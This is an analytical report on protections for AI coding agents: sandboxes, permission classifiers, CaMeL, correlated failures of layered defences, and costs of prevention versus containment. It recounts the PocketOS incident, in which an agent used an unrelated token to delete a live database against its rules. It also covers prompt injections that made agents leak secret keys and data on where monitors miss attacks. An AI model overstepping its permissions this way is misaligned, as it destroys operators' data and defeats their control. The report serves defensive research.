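| List of forbidden commands | 94.6% | 99.8% | 41.7% | 1.3% |

These percentages count individual checks, so an agent that passes five checks out of six may still have failed the task. Each restriction was also tested on its own set of two to four tasks, so the rows can't be ranked against each other. The drop under network isolation looks large because its tasks needed the network. Of the 162 checks that agents no longer passed with isolation on, 161 involved a required connection, and the results for the code itself hardly changed.

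One of these tasks was to repair a project's list of required packages and install them. With isolation on, Claude Code repaired the code but couldn't download the packages, and it passed 76% of the checks instead of 96%. The same block stopped a planted program that had otherwise sent data out during every installation. The task and the attack needed the same connection, so an on-off switch could only allow both or stop both. Installing the packages first and then closing the network, as the cloud version of Codex does, would keep the agent working, but a malicious package could still act during the installation.

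A list of forbidden commands slightly improved the agents' work. Without the list, the attack led agents in some tasks to copy a secret key into their report, which spoiled the report. The list prevented this by blocking the copy.

How much a restriction reduces task performance also depends heavily on the harness. When a model reviewed permission requests in Google's Gemini CLI, agents' pass rate on task checks fell by 2.3 points, and attack success fell from 100% to 3.3%. In Qwen Code, with the same reviewer and tasks, the pass rate fell by 44.6 points. An operator therefore can't assume that a loss measured in one harness applies to another.

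In *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, Singh and Srinivasa (2026) found a similar loss on tasks that involved no attack. With a restrictive sandbox, their agent completed six of eight harmless runs in one test and 12 of 24 in another. Every loss came from a task that required uploading a file. When a program outside the sandbox made approved uploads for the agent, the harmless tasks worked again, but attackers could then get secrets out through the same route. These tests were small and used one model, but they show why an operator should measure harm again after loosening a boundary to recover lost work.

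### Human attention

Sandboxing can save users a lot of attention. Anthropic reports that adding a sandbox to Claude Code cut permission prompts by 84%, because most commands inside the sandbox could run without approval. At that rate, someone who used to answer 50 prompts in a session would answer eight. Users might also answer the remaining prompts more carefully, since the testers in Anthropic's experiment refused fewer dangerous commands as they saw more prompts.

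Auto mode saves attention in a different way. Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production*, an article on Anthropic's product blog, that Claude Code now works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default. This figure doesn't measure how much useful work the agent does in that time.

People turn off protections that take too much of their attention. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point switched off permission checks or told the harness to stop asking about a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Testing a protection as if everyone leaves it on will therefore overstate both its drawbacks and its benefits.

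The number of denials is weak evidence of whether they were worth the interruption. At the software company Gusto, about 10% of sessions included an action that auto mode had denied, which Vorwerck presents as evidence that the classifier is useful. But at Anthropic's false-block rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless screened actions would have about a 10% chance of at least one mistaken denial. Mistaken denials alone could therefore account for Gusto's figure. Someone would have to read a sample of the denials to find out whether the classifier stopped anything harmful.

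### What CaMeL gave up for a guarantee

Most screens reduce the chance that an attack succeeds. CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in 2025, is designed to rule out one kind of attack altogether. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works:

1. A planning model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but nothing that an outsider could have written. It writes a short program that contains every step the agent may take.
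2. A separate model reads untrusted material, such as emails and web pages. It can extract or summarise information but can't call any tools.
3. An interpreter runs the program and tracks where each piece of data came from. Before each tool call, it can check a policy, such as a rule against sending private data to strangers.

Suppose the shop's owner asks the agent to read a customer's complaint and refund the order. The program would fetch the message, have the reading model extract the order number, and call the refund tool. Instructions planted in the message might make the model extract the wrong order number, but they can't add a step that emails out the customer list. Preventing the wrong refund would also require a policy.

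The planning model that writes the program can't see the message either, which is the main reason tasks fail. If the customer mentions that the parcel went to an old address, an ordinary agent can decide to check with the courier. CaMeL can check only if the planning model anticipated this case. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 41 defences, found that most can't support tasks in which the next step depends on what the agent reads.

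Estimates of the loss in task completion vary widely. According to Singh and Srinivasa, CaMeL's developers reported that it completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel work, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues found a larger loss on industrial maintenance tasks shared by a team of agents. Completion fell by an average of 21.6 points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. They had not switched on any policies, so the fixed plan alone caused the drop.

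Two other groups tested CaMeL alongside their own systems. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks, while SecureClaw and the privilege-policy system Progent each completed 59. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), CaMeL blocked every attack with its policies on but completed far fewer tasks. The researchers' own system, Randori, stopped nearly all attacks without that loss. Both groups had an interest in their own system doing better, and the *SecureClaw* test ran CaMeL through an adapter, which may have caused some of the failures. The seven-point drop in task completion originally reported for CaMeL still looks like the low end of the range.

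Later designs are meant to keep the protection without the fixed plan. The system in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) lets the agent choose its steps as it goes and uses a programming language's type system to control where data can flow. Its completion rates are similar to CaMeL's. Progent reduces task completion less. Singh and Srinivasa cite results in which it lowered completion on AgentDojo from 79.4% to 76.3% and attack success from 39.9% to 1.0%.

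Stronger models lose fewer completed tasks under CaMeL, but they also seem to need it less. In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo with no defense in place, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. On that test, CaMeL would reduce the number of tasks GPT-5.5 completes without preventing any successful attacks. However, the attacks were fixed in advance, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that attackers who adapt have succeeded against every leading model tested in a large public competition. The argument for a guarantee depends on attacks that nobody has tried yet, which no benchmark can count.

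### Whether protection lowers capability or raises it

Measured one task at a time, protection usually reduces what an agent can do. Caper, network isolation and CaMeL each reduced the share of work that agents completed in at least one fair comparison. The exceptions are mostly tasks where an accident or attack would have spoiled the work without protection. An agent with fewer permissions has fewer ways to solve a problem, and a sandbox's restrictions can block clever solutions as well as dangerous ones.

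The counterargument is that few people would let an unprotected agent work alone. Anthropic points out that a tight boundary lets the operator relax oversight, and that a company can use an agent with read-only access to a database much more widely than one that can change live data. Vorwerck describes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, who started an agent at 10 p.m. and found three proposed code changes in the morning. The engineer credits auto mode, because Nuro considered it too dangerous to skip permission checks and nobody was awake to answer prompts.

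Anthropic also reports that auto mode users at its business customers ship about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared body of code. But these users chose auto mode, and busy programmers, who would submit more changes anyway, have more reason to choose a tool that saves them prompts. The count also doesn't reflect the size or quality of the changes. A company could get better evidence by giving auto mode to a random half of its teams and counting the changes still in use a month later.

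Even the enthusiasts Vorwerck interviewed keep some decisions for themselves. One checks every step by hand when the agent touches live infrastructure, another reviews comments on colleagues' code before they go out, and a third has told auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Most of these actions have external effects that rollback can't undo.

The two sides use different baselines. A protected agent is less useful than one that may do anything, but more useful than one that must keep stopping or that nobody dares to use. If the shop's owner has an hour a day for the agent and spends ten minutes per task watching it work unprotected, it can attempt six tasks. With Caper, the owner spends two minutes checking each result, which allows 30. At SABER's rates, safely completed tasks would rise from about 3.4 a day to 14.6, even though the protected agent is less likely to finish any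 given task.

Harmful runs would also rise, from about 1.2 a day to 2.0, because Caper cut the rate of harm to about a third but the owner responded by giving the agent five times as much work. This doesn't count any runs that the owner would have stopped while watching. Ordinary tasks contain fewer traps than SABER's, so the real numbers should be much lower, but they would rise in the same proportion.

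## Testing whether the protections fail together

If a shop owner's screen misses 17% of harmful actions and the backups fail 10% of the time, 1.7% of harmful actions will do lasting damage, provided the backups are just as likely to fail on the actions the screen misses as on any others. If they are more likely to fail on those actions, the true figure could be nearly six times as high.

### Independence

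Two protections are independent if the chance that both fail on a harmful action equals the product of their separate chances:

P(both fail) = P(screen misses) × P(containment fails)

A second formula holds whether or not they are independent:

P(both fail) = P(screen misses) × P(containment fails, given that the screen missed)

An operator needs the conditional probability at the end of the second formula, because containment matters only when the screen misses a harmful action. Containment that works in 90% of ordinary tests may work much less often on the actions that the screen misses.

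Even when nobody knows the conditional chance, the separate failure rates, *p* and *q*, set limits on the answer:

max(0, *p* + *q* − 1) ≤ P(both fail) ≤ min(*p*, *q*)

If the screen misses 17% of harmful actions and the backups fail on 10%, both could fail together on anywhere from 0% to 10% of harmful actions. If the agent attempts 100 harmful actions a year, between 0 and 10 would cause lasting damage, compared with 1.7 if the failures are independent. At the upper limit, the backups fail after 59% of the screen's misses. Testing each protection separately can't show where the shop falls in this range.

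The more protections an operator adds, the more the chance that all of them fail depends on whether their failures are independent. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten safety methods that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If the methods always fail in the same situations, the chance is still 10%, so nine of the ten add no protection.

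### Two screens on the same commands

Anthropic's experiment with paid testers is a rare case where joint counts exist, because the testers and auto mode's classifier judged the same 1,053 dangerous commands. Anthropic published the totals and the number of times each side caught a command that the other allowed. The remaining counts follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
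|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 commands, and the testers missed 910. If these failures were independent, about 100 commands (116 × 910 ÷ 1,053) would have got past both, but 110 did. Testers caught 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked and only 5% of those it allowed, so they were least useful on the commands that the classifier missed.

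If the 1,053 commands were separate cases, chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time. Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used, and the evidence is weaker if many testers saw the same few. The dependence is also mild. Adding the testers' decisions would have cut the classifier's 116 misses to 110, compared with 100 if the two were independent. The reduction is small mainly because testers caught so little overall.

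The most likely explanation is that some commands look less dangerous than others to both people and models. Tiredness doesn't explain it, because only the testers got worse as their sessions went on.

Both of these protections are screens, so the counts don't carry over to a screen paired with a sandbox or a snapshot. No published study seems to give the same four counts for such a pair. Zhu and colleagues switched restrictions on and off one at a time, which measures each restriction's effect but not how their failures overlap. Wu and colleagues tested Caper's container and approver together, but didn't report how much of the harm that got past the approver would have been stopped or reversed by a separate protection. Multiplying a classifier's miss rate by a sandbox's failure rate therefore assumes that the two fail independently, which seems to be untested.

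### What happened with separately written software

Software engineers argued decades ago about whether backups fail together. Spare parts make hardware more reliable because parts wear out at different times. But software faults are design mistakes, and every copy of a program contains the same ones. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that the success of spare hardware doesn't show that spare software will work as well. Supporters of N-version programming hoped to avoid shared mistakes by having several teams write the same program separately. The system would run all the versions and accept the majority answer.

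In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether independently written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a small missile-defence program from a single specification, and the researchers ran each version on a million inputs. The versions were reliable, failing on about 0.07% of inputs on average, and six never failed. If the failures had been independent, two or more versions would have failed together on about 126 inputs, but they did so on 1,255.

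Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, traced the failures to their causes. Some programmers had made the same logical mistake, while others had made different mistakes that caused failures on the same difficult inputs. The researchers concluded that small changes in how the teams worked, such as using different programming languages, would not have helped much. An operator who switches the second screen to another company's model, but gives it the same text to read, is making a similarly small change.

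Supporters of N-version programming objected that the students had worked on a small problem, without the strict development rules and testing that the method requires. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of these critics of describing their work inaccurately. Their own claim was fairly narrow. They had rejected the assumption that these programs fail independently, which means that multiplying the failure rates overstates how much extra versions help, though extra versions may still be useful. The critics may be right that better methods would have reduced the overlap in failures, but the remaining overlap would still need to be measured, not assumed to be zero.

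Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming that failures are independent when the required failure rate is extremely low, because the test would take too long. Even a moderate target requires many trials. To show with 95% confidence that two protections fail together on fewer than one in 10,000 harmful actions, a tester would need about 30,000 harmful actions without a joint failure.

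Cost used to limit N-version programming, since three versions cost roughly three times as much as one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that language models have made extra versions cheap, and that people have begun experimenting with the method again. A shop owner could now ask a model to write three separate programs that check cancellations. But if the same model writes all three from the same instructions, they will probably share more mistakes than the students' programs did.

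### Why some pairs do better than independence

The theory explains why separate teams aren't enough. In 1985, Eckhardt and Lee modelled versions whose authors never communicate and make their mistakes independently. Each input has its own difficulty, meaning the chance that a randomly chosen version fails on it. The chance that two versions fail on the same input is then:

P(both fail) = (average difficulty)² + variance of the difficulty

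The variance can't be negative, so the versions always fail together more often than independence predicts, unless every input is equally hard. In 1989, Littlewood and Miller extended the model to versions developed by different methods, A and B, which may find different inputs hard:

P(both fail) = average difficulty for A × average difficulty for B + covariance of the two

The covariance can be negative, and then the pair does better than independence. Suppose that half of an agent's harmful actions are plain, such as deleting a paid order with the ordinary database tool. The other half are disguised, such as running a harmless-looking program that sends customer data to a stranger. The failure rates here are invented:

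| Kind of action | One screen | Another screen | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 2% | 2% | 32% |
| Disguised | 32% | 32% | 2% |
| Average | 17% | 17% | 17% |

All three protections have the same average failure rate, and if their failures were independent, any two would fail together on 2.9% of actions. But the two screens fail together on 5.1%, because both often miss disguised actions. Either screen and the sandbox fail together on only 0.6%. The sandbox blocks access to the unapproved address even if no one recognises the program, and the screen can catch an obviously wrong deletion that the sandbox has to permit.

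The best argument for combining screening with containment, instead of adding a second screen, depends on the two having different weaknesses, which is plausible but not guaranteed. A harmful deletion can look like part of the job and also be within the sandbox's limits, so both protections miss it. If most of an agent's harmful actions are like that, the covariance between the two protections' failures is positive, and the combination fails more often than the product of their failure rates would suggest.

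### Common causes

A common cause is one fault that defeats two or more protections at once. An operator can find many of them on a diagram of the system, without any statistics, by checking what each protection relies on. Five deserve attention in any agent's set-up:

| Common cause | Why the protections fail together | How to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| One credential reaches both the data and the backups | An agent that wrongly deletes the data can delete the backups too | Keep a backup under an account that none of the agent's credentials can change |
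| The same model acts and judges | A false belief behind the action also makes it look acceptable | Give the judge evidence that the agent didn't have, and add fixed rules |
| The agent starts its own rollback | An agent that sees nothing wrong has no reason to undo anything | Let an alarm, a separate check or a person start the rollback |
| The harness can waive the sandbox | One bad approval both allows the action and removes the boundary | Turn off reruns outside the sandbox |
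| Reviewers relax because a sandbox exists | A gap in the sandbox becomes a gap in the review | Review whatever could do harm inside the sandbox as well |

The best evidence that protections fail together comes from cases where the agent controls its own rollback. In Wu and colleagues' tests of YoloFS, the snapshots were intact, but in about a third of the runs the mistake that caused the damage also kept the agent from restoring them.

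Some products deliberately relax review. Codex's reviewer, for example, never receives actions inside the sandbox, so its miss rate for harm there is 100%. People probably also become careless when they know a sandbox is there, but nobody appears to have measured this for agents.

Using the same model to act and to judge may be less of a problem than it seems, because the judge can receive different information. For example, the agent's explanations can't mislead auto mode's classifier, because it never sees them. A judge from another company would fail in the same cases if it had the same inadequate information.

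Knight and Leveson's 27 versions also shared a specification, which choosing different programmers would not have changed. In the shop, the protections share the owner's idea of a stale order. If the owner forgets about pre-orders, the classifier has no rule that protects them, the program that checks the outbox looks for the wrong thing, and the alarm for missing orders doesn't go off. Even if the protections share no code, credential or model, they could all fail to catch the deletion of 30 paid orders.

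Dung and Mai compared seven methods of making AI models safe, such as training on human feedback, against seven conditions under which a method might fail. They tentatively concluded that many of the conditions affect several methods at once, though with notable variation. The analysis is theoretical, and it leaves out monitoring and other controls on a finished system, so it doesn't cover screens or sandboxes. But one of the conditions applies to them too, which is an unwillingness to accept the "safety tax", meaning the money or performance given up for a protection. For example, a user who finds both the screen and the sandbox annoying may switch both off.

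They also recommend that researchers often favour a method with unusual weaknesses over a more reliable one that fails in the same situations as the rest. Likewise, a second backup that works only 80% of the time may be more useful to the shop than a better classifier, if the backup survives the mistakes that every classifier misses.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental companies. On 24 April 2026, Cursor's agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a test copy of its service. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, a post by PocketOS's founder, Crane, describes what followed. A login didn't match, and the agent decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume. It found an access token for the hosting company, Railway, in a file unrelated to its job, and used the token to delete the live database.

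Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know that it could also delete databases. The project's rules and Cursor's instructions prohibited the agent from taking destructive actions unless asked. When Crane demanded an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. A model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence, but this one fits what happened.

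Crane wrote that every Railway token has full power. In Railway's account of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab replies that customers could limit a token to one workspace or project, but concedes that the set-up process made the broadest choice the easiest. Crane and Railway can both be partly right, because those limits determine which projects a token can reach, not what it can do there, and Crane wanted a token that could only manage web addresses.

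Crane and Abdelwahab also differ on the backups. Crane wrote that Railway kept them on the same volume as the data, so both disappeared and the newest usable copy was three months old. Abdelwahab says that the deletion also covered the customer's backups and made them look unavailable, but that Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site.

Crane wrote the post before the data was recovered, so it doesn't establish what PocketOS lost. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that both sides later confirmed that Railway had restored the data. Crane and Railway's chief executive both said this took 30 minutes once the chief executive got involved. According to Abdelwahab, PocketOS got all of the data back, so it apparently lost none permanently, but the disruption was serious. Customers arrived on Saturday to collect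 rental cars, and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day reconstructing the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

The main common cause here is clearly that one token could reach both the data and the backups. When the agent used that token to delete the volume, the ordinary backups became unavailable too, however reliable they had been against other faults. The off-site copies survived because the token couldn't reach them. In the formula, the conditional chance of failure was about 100% for the ordinary backups and low for the off-site copies.

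The screens that Crane describes were written instructions, so the agent that issued the command to delete the volume was also responsible for checking whether the command was allowed. Cursor also advertised protections against destructive commands, but no such protection stopped this one.

Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions should have been an independent protection, because it doesn't depend on anyone's judgement. But it covered only deletions that a person made in Railway's dashboard, while requests from programs took effect immediately. Another customer had lost a volume through the same kind of request on 13 April, according to *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, where an employee explained that the delay didn't apply. Railway now delays deletions requested by programs as well as those made in the dashboard, and also delays deleting the backups.

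The accounts give no sign that the agent controlled the rollback or that a harness waived a sandbox, since none of them mentions a sandbox. It is harder to tell whether anyone became less careful because of the protections. Crane told ABC News that people don't fully understand the risks, adding "because I thought we were protected". That suggests misplaced confidence, but not that it changed how anyone supervised the agent.

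### The lost television edit

The deleted season of the Swedish version of *The Challenge* is much weaker evidence about agents, though it looks similar and Tom's Hardware reported it that way. The newspaper Aftonbladet attributed the claim that an agent deleted the season to unnamed sources. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* ("TV4 postpones premiere"; Örn, 2026) summarises that first report, in which the broadcaster TV4 confirmed a technical breakdown but said it knew nothing about any AI involvement.

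*AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show* (Gil, 2026) reports that TV4's later investigation traced the loss to human error at the production company, Mastiff, not to AI. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports the same finding. TV4 isn't a neutral party, but its statement comes from a named source and the original claim doesn't. The most likely explanation for now is that a person deleted the edit.

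Only the raw footage survived, because the backup had also failed, and TV4 moved the premiere from 22 November to 2027.

These accounts give no evidence of a common cause, because nobody has said why the backup failed or whether the deletion contributed. The backup may already have been broken. A backup that never works fails independently of any other protection, because its chance of failure is 100% whether or not the other one fails. Multiplying their separate failure probabilities therefore gives the correct probability that both fail. Since even a useless protection can be independent, a test must measure how often each protection fails as well as whether they fail together.

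The July 2026 incident in which Claude Opus 5 wiped a live database ended better, though the only account of it began as a Reddit post. The agent had direct access to the database, and the wipe affected all 22 tables. According to Antipov, the developer could rebuild most of the content from backups and from copies held elsewhere, which the wipe had not reached.

### A test procedure

When two protections are both on, each can hide the other's faults. If the screen blocks a deletion, nobody learns that the backup snapshot is empty. The screen may allow the same deletion next time, because a classifier's decisions can vary between runs. An operator therefore has to test what happens with one protection turned off.

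The shop's owner could do it this way:

1. Build a copy of the shop with invented customers, test accounts for email and payments, and passwords that work nowhere else.
2. Decide what counts as a containment failure. It might be any message to the wrong person, or the loss of more than an hour's orders after a restore.
3. Collect harmful actions, including every one that the screen is known to have missed. Past accidents, near misses and published incidents are all good sources.
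4. Send each action to the screen several times without running it, and record the decisions.
5. Turn the screen off and run every action against the containment alone, resetting the copy each time. Replay the actions from a script, because an agent might choose different ones when nothing blocks it.
6. Turn the screen back on and disable one part of the containment at a time: the sandbox, the snapshots, then the outbox. Note whether the screen's decisions change and what gets through.
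7. Break whatever the protections share. Give the test agent the most powerful password on the machine, cut the connection to the company that runs the model, fill the disk, and stop the harness halfway through a task. Record every protection that fails each time.

Steps 4 and 5 together produce the table that is missing from the published research. Suppose the owner tests 200 harmful actions and gets these results:

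| | Containment worked | Containment failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen blocked | 152 | 8 | 160 |
| Screen missed | 28 | 12 | 40 |
| Total | 180 | 20 | 200 |

The screen misses 20% of the 200 actions, and the containment fails on 10%. If these failures were independent, both protections would be expected to fail on four actions, but both fail on 12. The containment fails on 30% of the actions the screen misses and only 5% of those it blocks. The owner should use the 30% figure when estimating harm.

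Only the 40 actions the screen missed can be used to estimate how often containment fails when the screen does. With so few, the true rate could be anywhere from about 17% to 47%. Even if containment had worked on all 40, it might still fail on up to 7% of such actions. Extra testing time is therefore better spent finding more misses than running more actions that the screen always blocks. The owner should also read the 12 joint failures one by one. If ten of them involve the same password, changing who holds it will do more good than a better estimate.

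The list of misses goes out of date when anyone changes the screen. After Anthropic strengthened auto mode's classifier, Apollo Research retested it on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Containment that handled the old misses may not handle the new ones, so the owner should repeat the test after each change.

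Someone other than the owner should choose at least some of the harmful actions to test. An owner who forgot about pre-orders when writing the agent's instructions will probably forget them again when writing the test.

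## Dividing effort between prevention and containment

An operator who has measured how often the screen and the snapshots fail, separately and together, can work out which one to spend the next day of work on. The answer differs between databases and email because restoring a snapshot undoes most of the damage to a database but none of the damage from a sent email.

### The shop's database

Suppose the shop has grown, and its agent now attempts one harmful change to the order database each month. Each change would cost $100,000 if it went through and nobody restored the data. A screen that misses 17% of these changes would, on its own, leave an expected loss of $17,000 a month. Snapshots that recover 90% of the damage would, on their own, leave $10,000. If the two fail independently, using both would reduce the expected loss to $100,000 × 0.17 × 0.10, or $1,700 a month.

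Now add a 5% chance that a single fault defeats both, such as a password that lets the agent switch off the screen and delete the snapshots. In those cases the shop loses the full $100,000, and in the other 95% the expected loss is still $1,700:

0.05 × $100,000 + 0.95 × $1,700 = $6,615

The common cause now accounts for about three-quarters of the loss. (This takes 17% and 10% as the failure rates when the common cause is absent. If the measured rates already include it, the total is about $5,600.) It also determines which improvement is worth most:

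| Improvement | Expected loss per month | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| None | $6,615 | |
| Halve the screen's miss rate | $5,808 | $807 |
| Halve the share of damage that snapshots don't recover | $5,808 | $807 |
| Halve the chance of the common cause | $4,158 | $2,457 |

The owner should therefore move the snapshots to an account that the agent's password can't reach before looking for a better classifier.

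Each protection also makes the other less valuable. Ignoring the common cause, the screen would save $83,000 a month on its own but only $8,300 when added to the snapshots. It is still well worth adding if it is cheap to run. If the agent makes 5,000 harmless database changes a month, a false-block rate of 0.4% stops 20 of them, which costs $100 at $5 of staff time per block.

Human approval of every change is much harder to justify. At 30 seconds each, 5,000 approvals take about 42 hours. Anthropic's paid testers refused only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier had missed. At that rate, approval would remove about 5% of the remaining $6,615, or about $340 a month, which is roughly $8 per hour of review.

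### Customer emails

With the same figures for email, the agent attempts one harmful message a month, such as sending the customer list to a stranger, and each would do $100,000 of damage. Snapshots can't undo any of this damage, so the expected monthly loss is $100,000 with snapshots alone and $17,000 with the screen, whether or not there are snapshots. Halving the screen's miss rate would save $8,500 a month, compared with $850 for the database with working snapshots and no common cause of failure.

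Containment can still help, but only if it acts before the message is sent. Suppose the shop's template-only email tool blocks 95% of the harmful messages. The tool alone would leave $5,000, and adding the screen would reduce that to $850 if the two fail independently.

The $100,000 is harder to estimate for a leak than for a lost table. Cook and Graham (1977), in *The Demand for Insurance and Protection*, studied things that money can't replace, such as good health or family snapshots. They found that the right value for protecting such a thing lies between what its owner would pay to avoid losing it and what would fully compensate the owner for the loss. For a customer whose home address has reached a violent former partner, those two amounts may be very far apart, and perhaps no sum would fully compensate them.

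Cook and Graham also showed that a rational person typically won't fully insure something irreplaceable, even at a fair price. A payout that makes an extra dollar worth as much after the loss as before it can still leave the person worse off. Compensating customers from a fund is therefore a poor substitute for stopping the email. The owner should also use the value customers place on their privacy, because customers bear most of the harm.

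### When one protection replaces the other

Economists have studied this choice since Ehrlich and Becker (1972) published *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection*. Self-protection lowers the chance of a loss, and self-insurance lowers its size. Grossklags, Christin and Chuang (2008), in *Secure or Insure?*, applied the distinction to computer security, citing firewalls as self-protection and backups as self-insurance. They note that disconnecting a computer from a network does both, and so can a sandbox.

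In their model, the expected loss is:

*p* × *L* × (1 − *s*) × (1 − *H*)

Here *p* is the chance of an attack, *L* is the loss, *s* is the share of the loss that self-insurance covers, and *H* is the level of protection. With one harmful change a month, a loss of $100,000, *s* = 0.9 and *H* = 0.83, the formula gives the same $1,700 as before.

In the model, each unit of protection or self-insurance has a fixed price, and each unit of one lowers the value of the other. A single operator's cheapest plan is therefore complete protection, complete self-insurance or neither. Real protections don't have a fixed price per unit, though. Reducing a miss rate from 17% to 1% probably costs far more than reducing it from 100% to 84%, so two fairly good protections are usually cheaper than one that is nearly perfect.

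The value of containment also depends on how often the loss occurs. Gill and Ilahi (2000) explain in *Economic Insecurity, Individual Behavior and Social Policy* that Ehrlich and Becker found that self-insurance doesn't get cheaper as a loss becomes rarer, whereas a fairly priced insurance policy does. With the screen in place, the shop's snapshots save $15,300 a month, again leaving the common cause aside. If clearer instructions reduced the harmful changes to one every ten years, the snapshots would save about $130 a month but still cost the same to keep. Copy-on-write snapshots might still be worth it, but a monthly restore drill by a paid engineer probably wouldn't be. An insurance policy suits such rare losses better, although a payout doesn't bring back the orders.

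The choice also depends on how the operator measures risk. In *Strategic Risk Reduction*, Chong (2026) modelled a single possible loss under two common measures. One of them, Value-at-Risk at the 95% level, is the loss that the operator will not exceed in 95% of months. Chong proved that under this measure the best plan never needs spending on both prevention and containment. For example, if a better screen lowers the chance of a $100,000 loss to 4% a month, Value-at-Risk is zero, as it would be for a loss of any size, so snapshots appear to be worthless.

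Tail Value-at-Risk is the average loss over the worst 5% of months. In the same example it is $80,000, because the loss occurs in four out of five of those months. Snapshots that recover 90% of the loss would lower it to $8,000. Under this measure, the best plan can combine spending on prevention and containment. An operator who wants to survive the bad months, not just do well in ordinary ones, should use Tail Value-at-Risk.

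Chong also points out that the costs of prevention and recovery can interact. The two compete when they draw on the same budget and staff, but a shared upgrade can make both cheaper. At the shop, a log of the agent's actions, stored where the agent can't change it, would help screen the agent's next action and help the owner decide what to restore.

Assigning prevention and containment to separate teams can distort the balance between them. *National Adversity* (Ihori and McGuire, 2008) illustrates this with an island that can build dikes to make floods rarer and stockpile food to reduce the harm they cause. If the island floods every other year, it must save a full year's supply in its one dry year, but if it floods every six years, it can spread the saving over five. Dikes therefore reduce the amount the island must save each dry year. When the stockpile fully covers the loss, people are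 equally well off in wet and dry years, so this reduction is the only remaining benefit of dikes, and a government that overlooks it builds none.

A company could make a milder version of this mistake if one team manages the agent's permissions and another manages backups. Better screening saves the backup team hours of restoring data, but the permissions team mostly hears complaints about blocked work. The effect should be weaker than on the island because keeping snapshots, unlike stockpiling, doesn't get cheaper when losses become rarer.

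### Dangers that nobody foresaw

All these calculations assume that the operator knows what might go wrong. In *Searching for safety*, the political scientist Wildavsky (1987) argued that people often don't. Researchers on public risk such as Lodge (2009) distinguish anticipation, such as building defences before a disaster, from resilience, which includes dealing with its aftermath. Wildavsky thought resilience was usually better, and described it as learning from error how to recover in better shape. He argued that people find safe practices partly by taking risks, and that every safety measure accepts one danger to avoid another.

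The argument fits AI agents well. Most of the forbidden actions that Yang and colleagues recorded broke a rule that nobody had given the agent, but an owner can restore data from a snapshot without having stated the rule beforehand. After restoring the first deleted pre-order, the owner can also write a rule to protect the rest.

But people can learn this way only from errors they survive. Wildavsky accepted that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. Wildavsky and Weiner had already written in *The Prophylactic Presidency* (1978) that where the slightest error could lead to catastrophe, people would need to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover. The shop would survive losing a day's orders but might not survive leaking its whole customer list.

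This reply again depends on foresight, since someone has to know in advance which errors are unsurvivable. A boundary requires less foresight than a screen, because the owner only needs to realise that misuse could be serious to decide to disconnect the mail server.

### Which protection should lead

Anthropic's engineers recommend designing the boundary around the agent first and then using models to steer its behaviour, mainly because any model-based check sometimes fails, and "the deterministic boundary is what gets hit when everything probabilistic misses." They also observe that training and safeguards have steadily made failures less likely, while the possible damage keeps growing as agents gain abilities and access. If that continues, limiting the damage will matter more each year. They still want model-based checks to overlap with the boundary and to cover places where a boundary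 isn't available. They describe auto mode as one layer inside a sandbox rather than a substitute for it.

Willison (2026), in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, is more sceptical of model-based protection against prompt injection because its decisions aren't deterministic, and wants coding agents to run by default in a sandbox that restricts files and network connections. Willison has worried about malicious packages since auto mode launched in March, when its default rules let the agent install any packages the project already listed. An attack through one compromised package, LiteLLM, had come to light that morning.

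Predictability is an advantage, but it also means that a gap in a fixed rule lets the same action through every time, as with the uploads that Cowork's proxy allowed. A sandbox that lets the agent email customers also can't check whether a particular email is right. Most useful agents need a few openings like this, and something has to judge what passes through them.

The case for screening is strongest where the harm cannot be undone. Anthropic prefers to inspect tool results before the agent reads them, even though this adds delay. Once planted text has led an agent to send data out, the log records only a successful, authorised request, so there may be nothing to alert anyone. Auto mode's launch rules also took reversibility into account. They let the agent delete files in the project folder, but not irreversibly destroy files that already existed.

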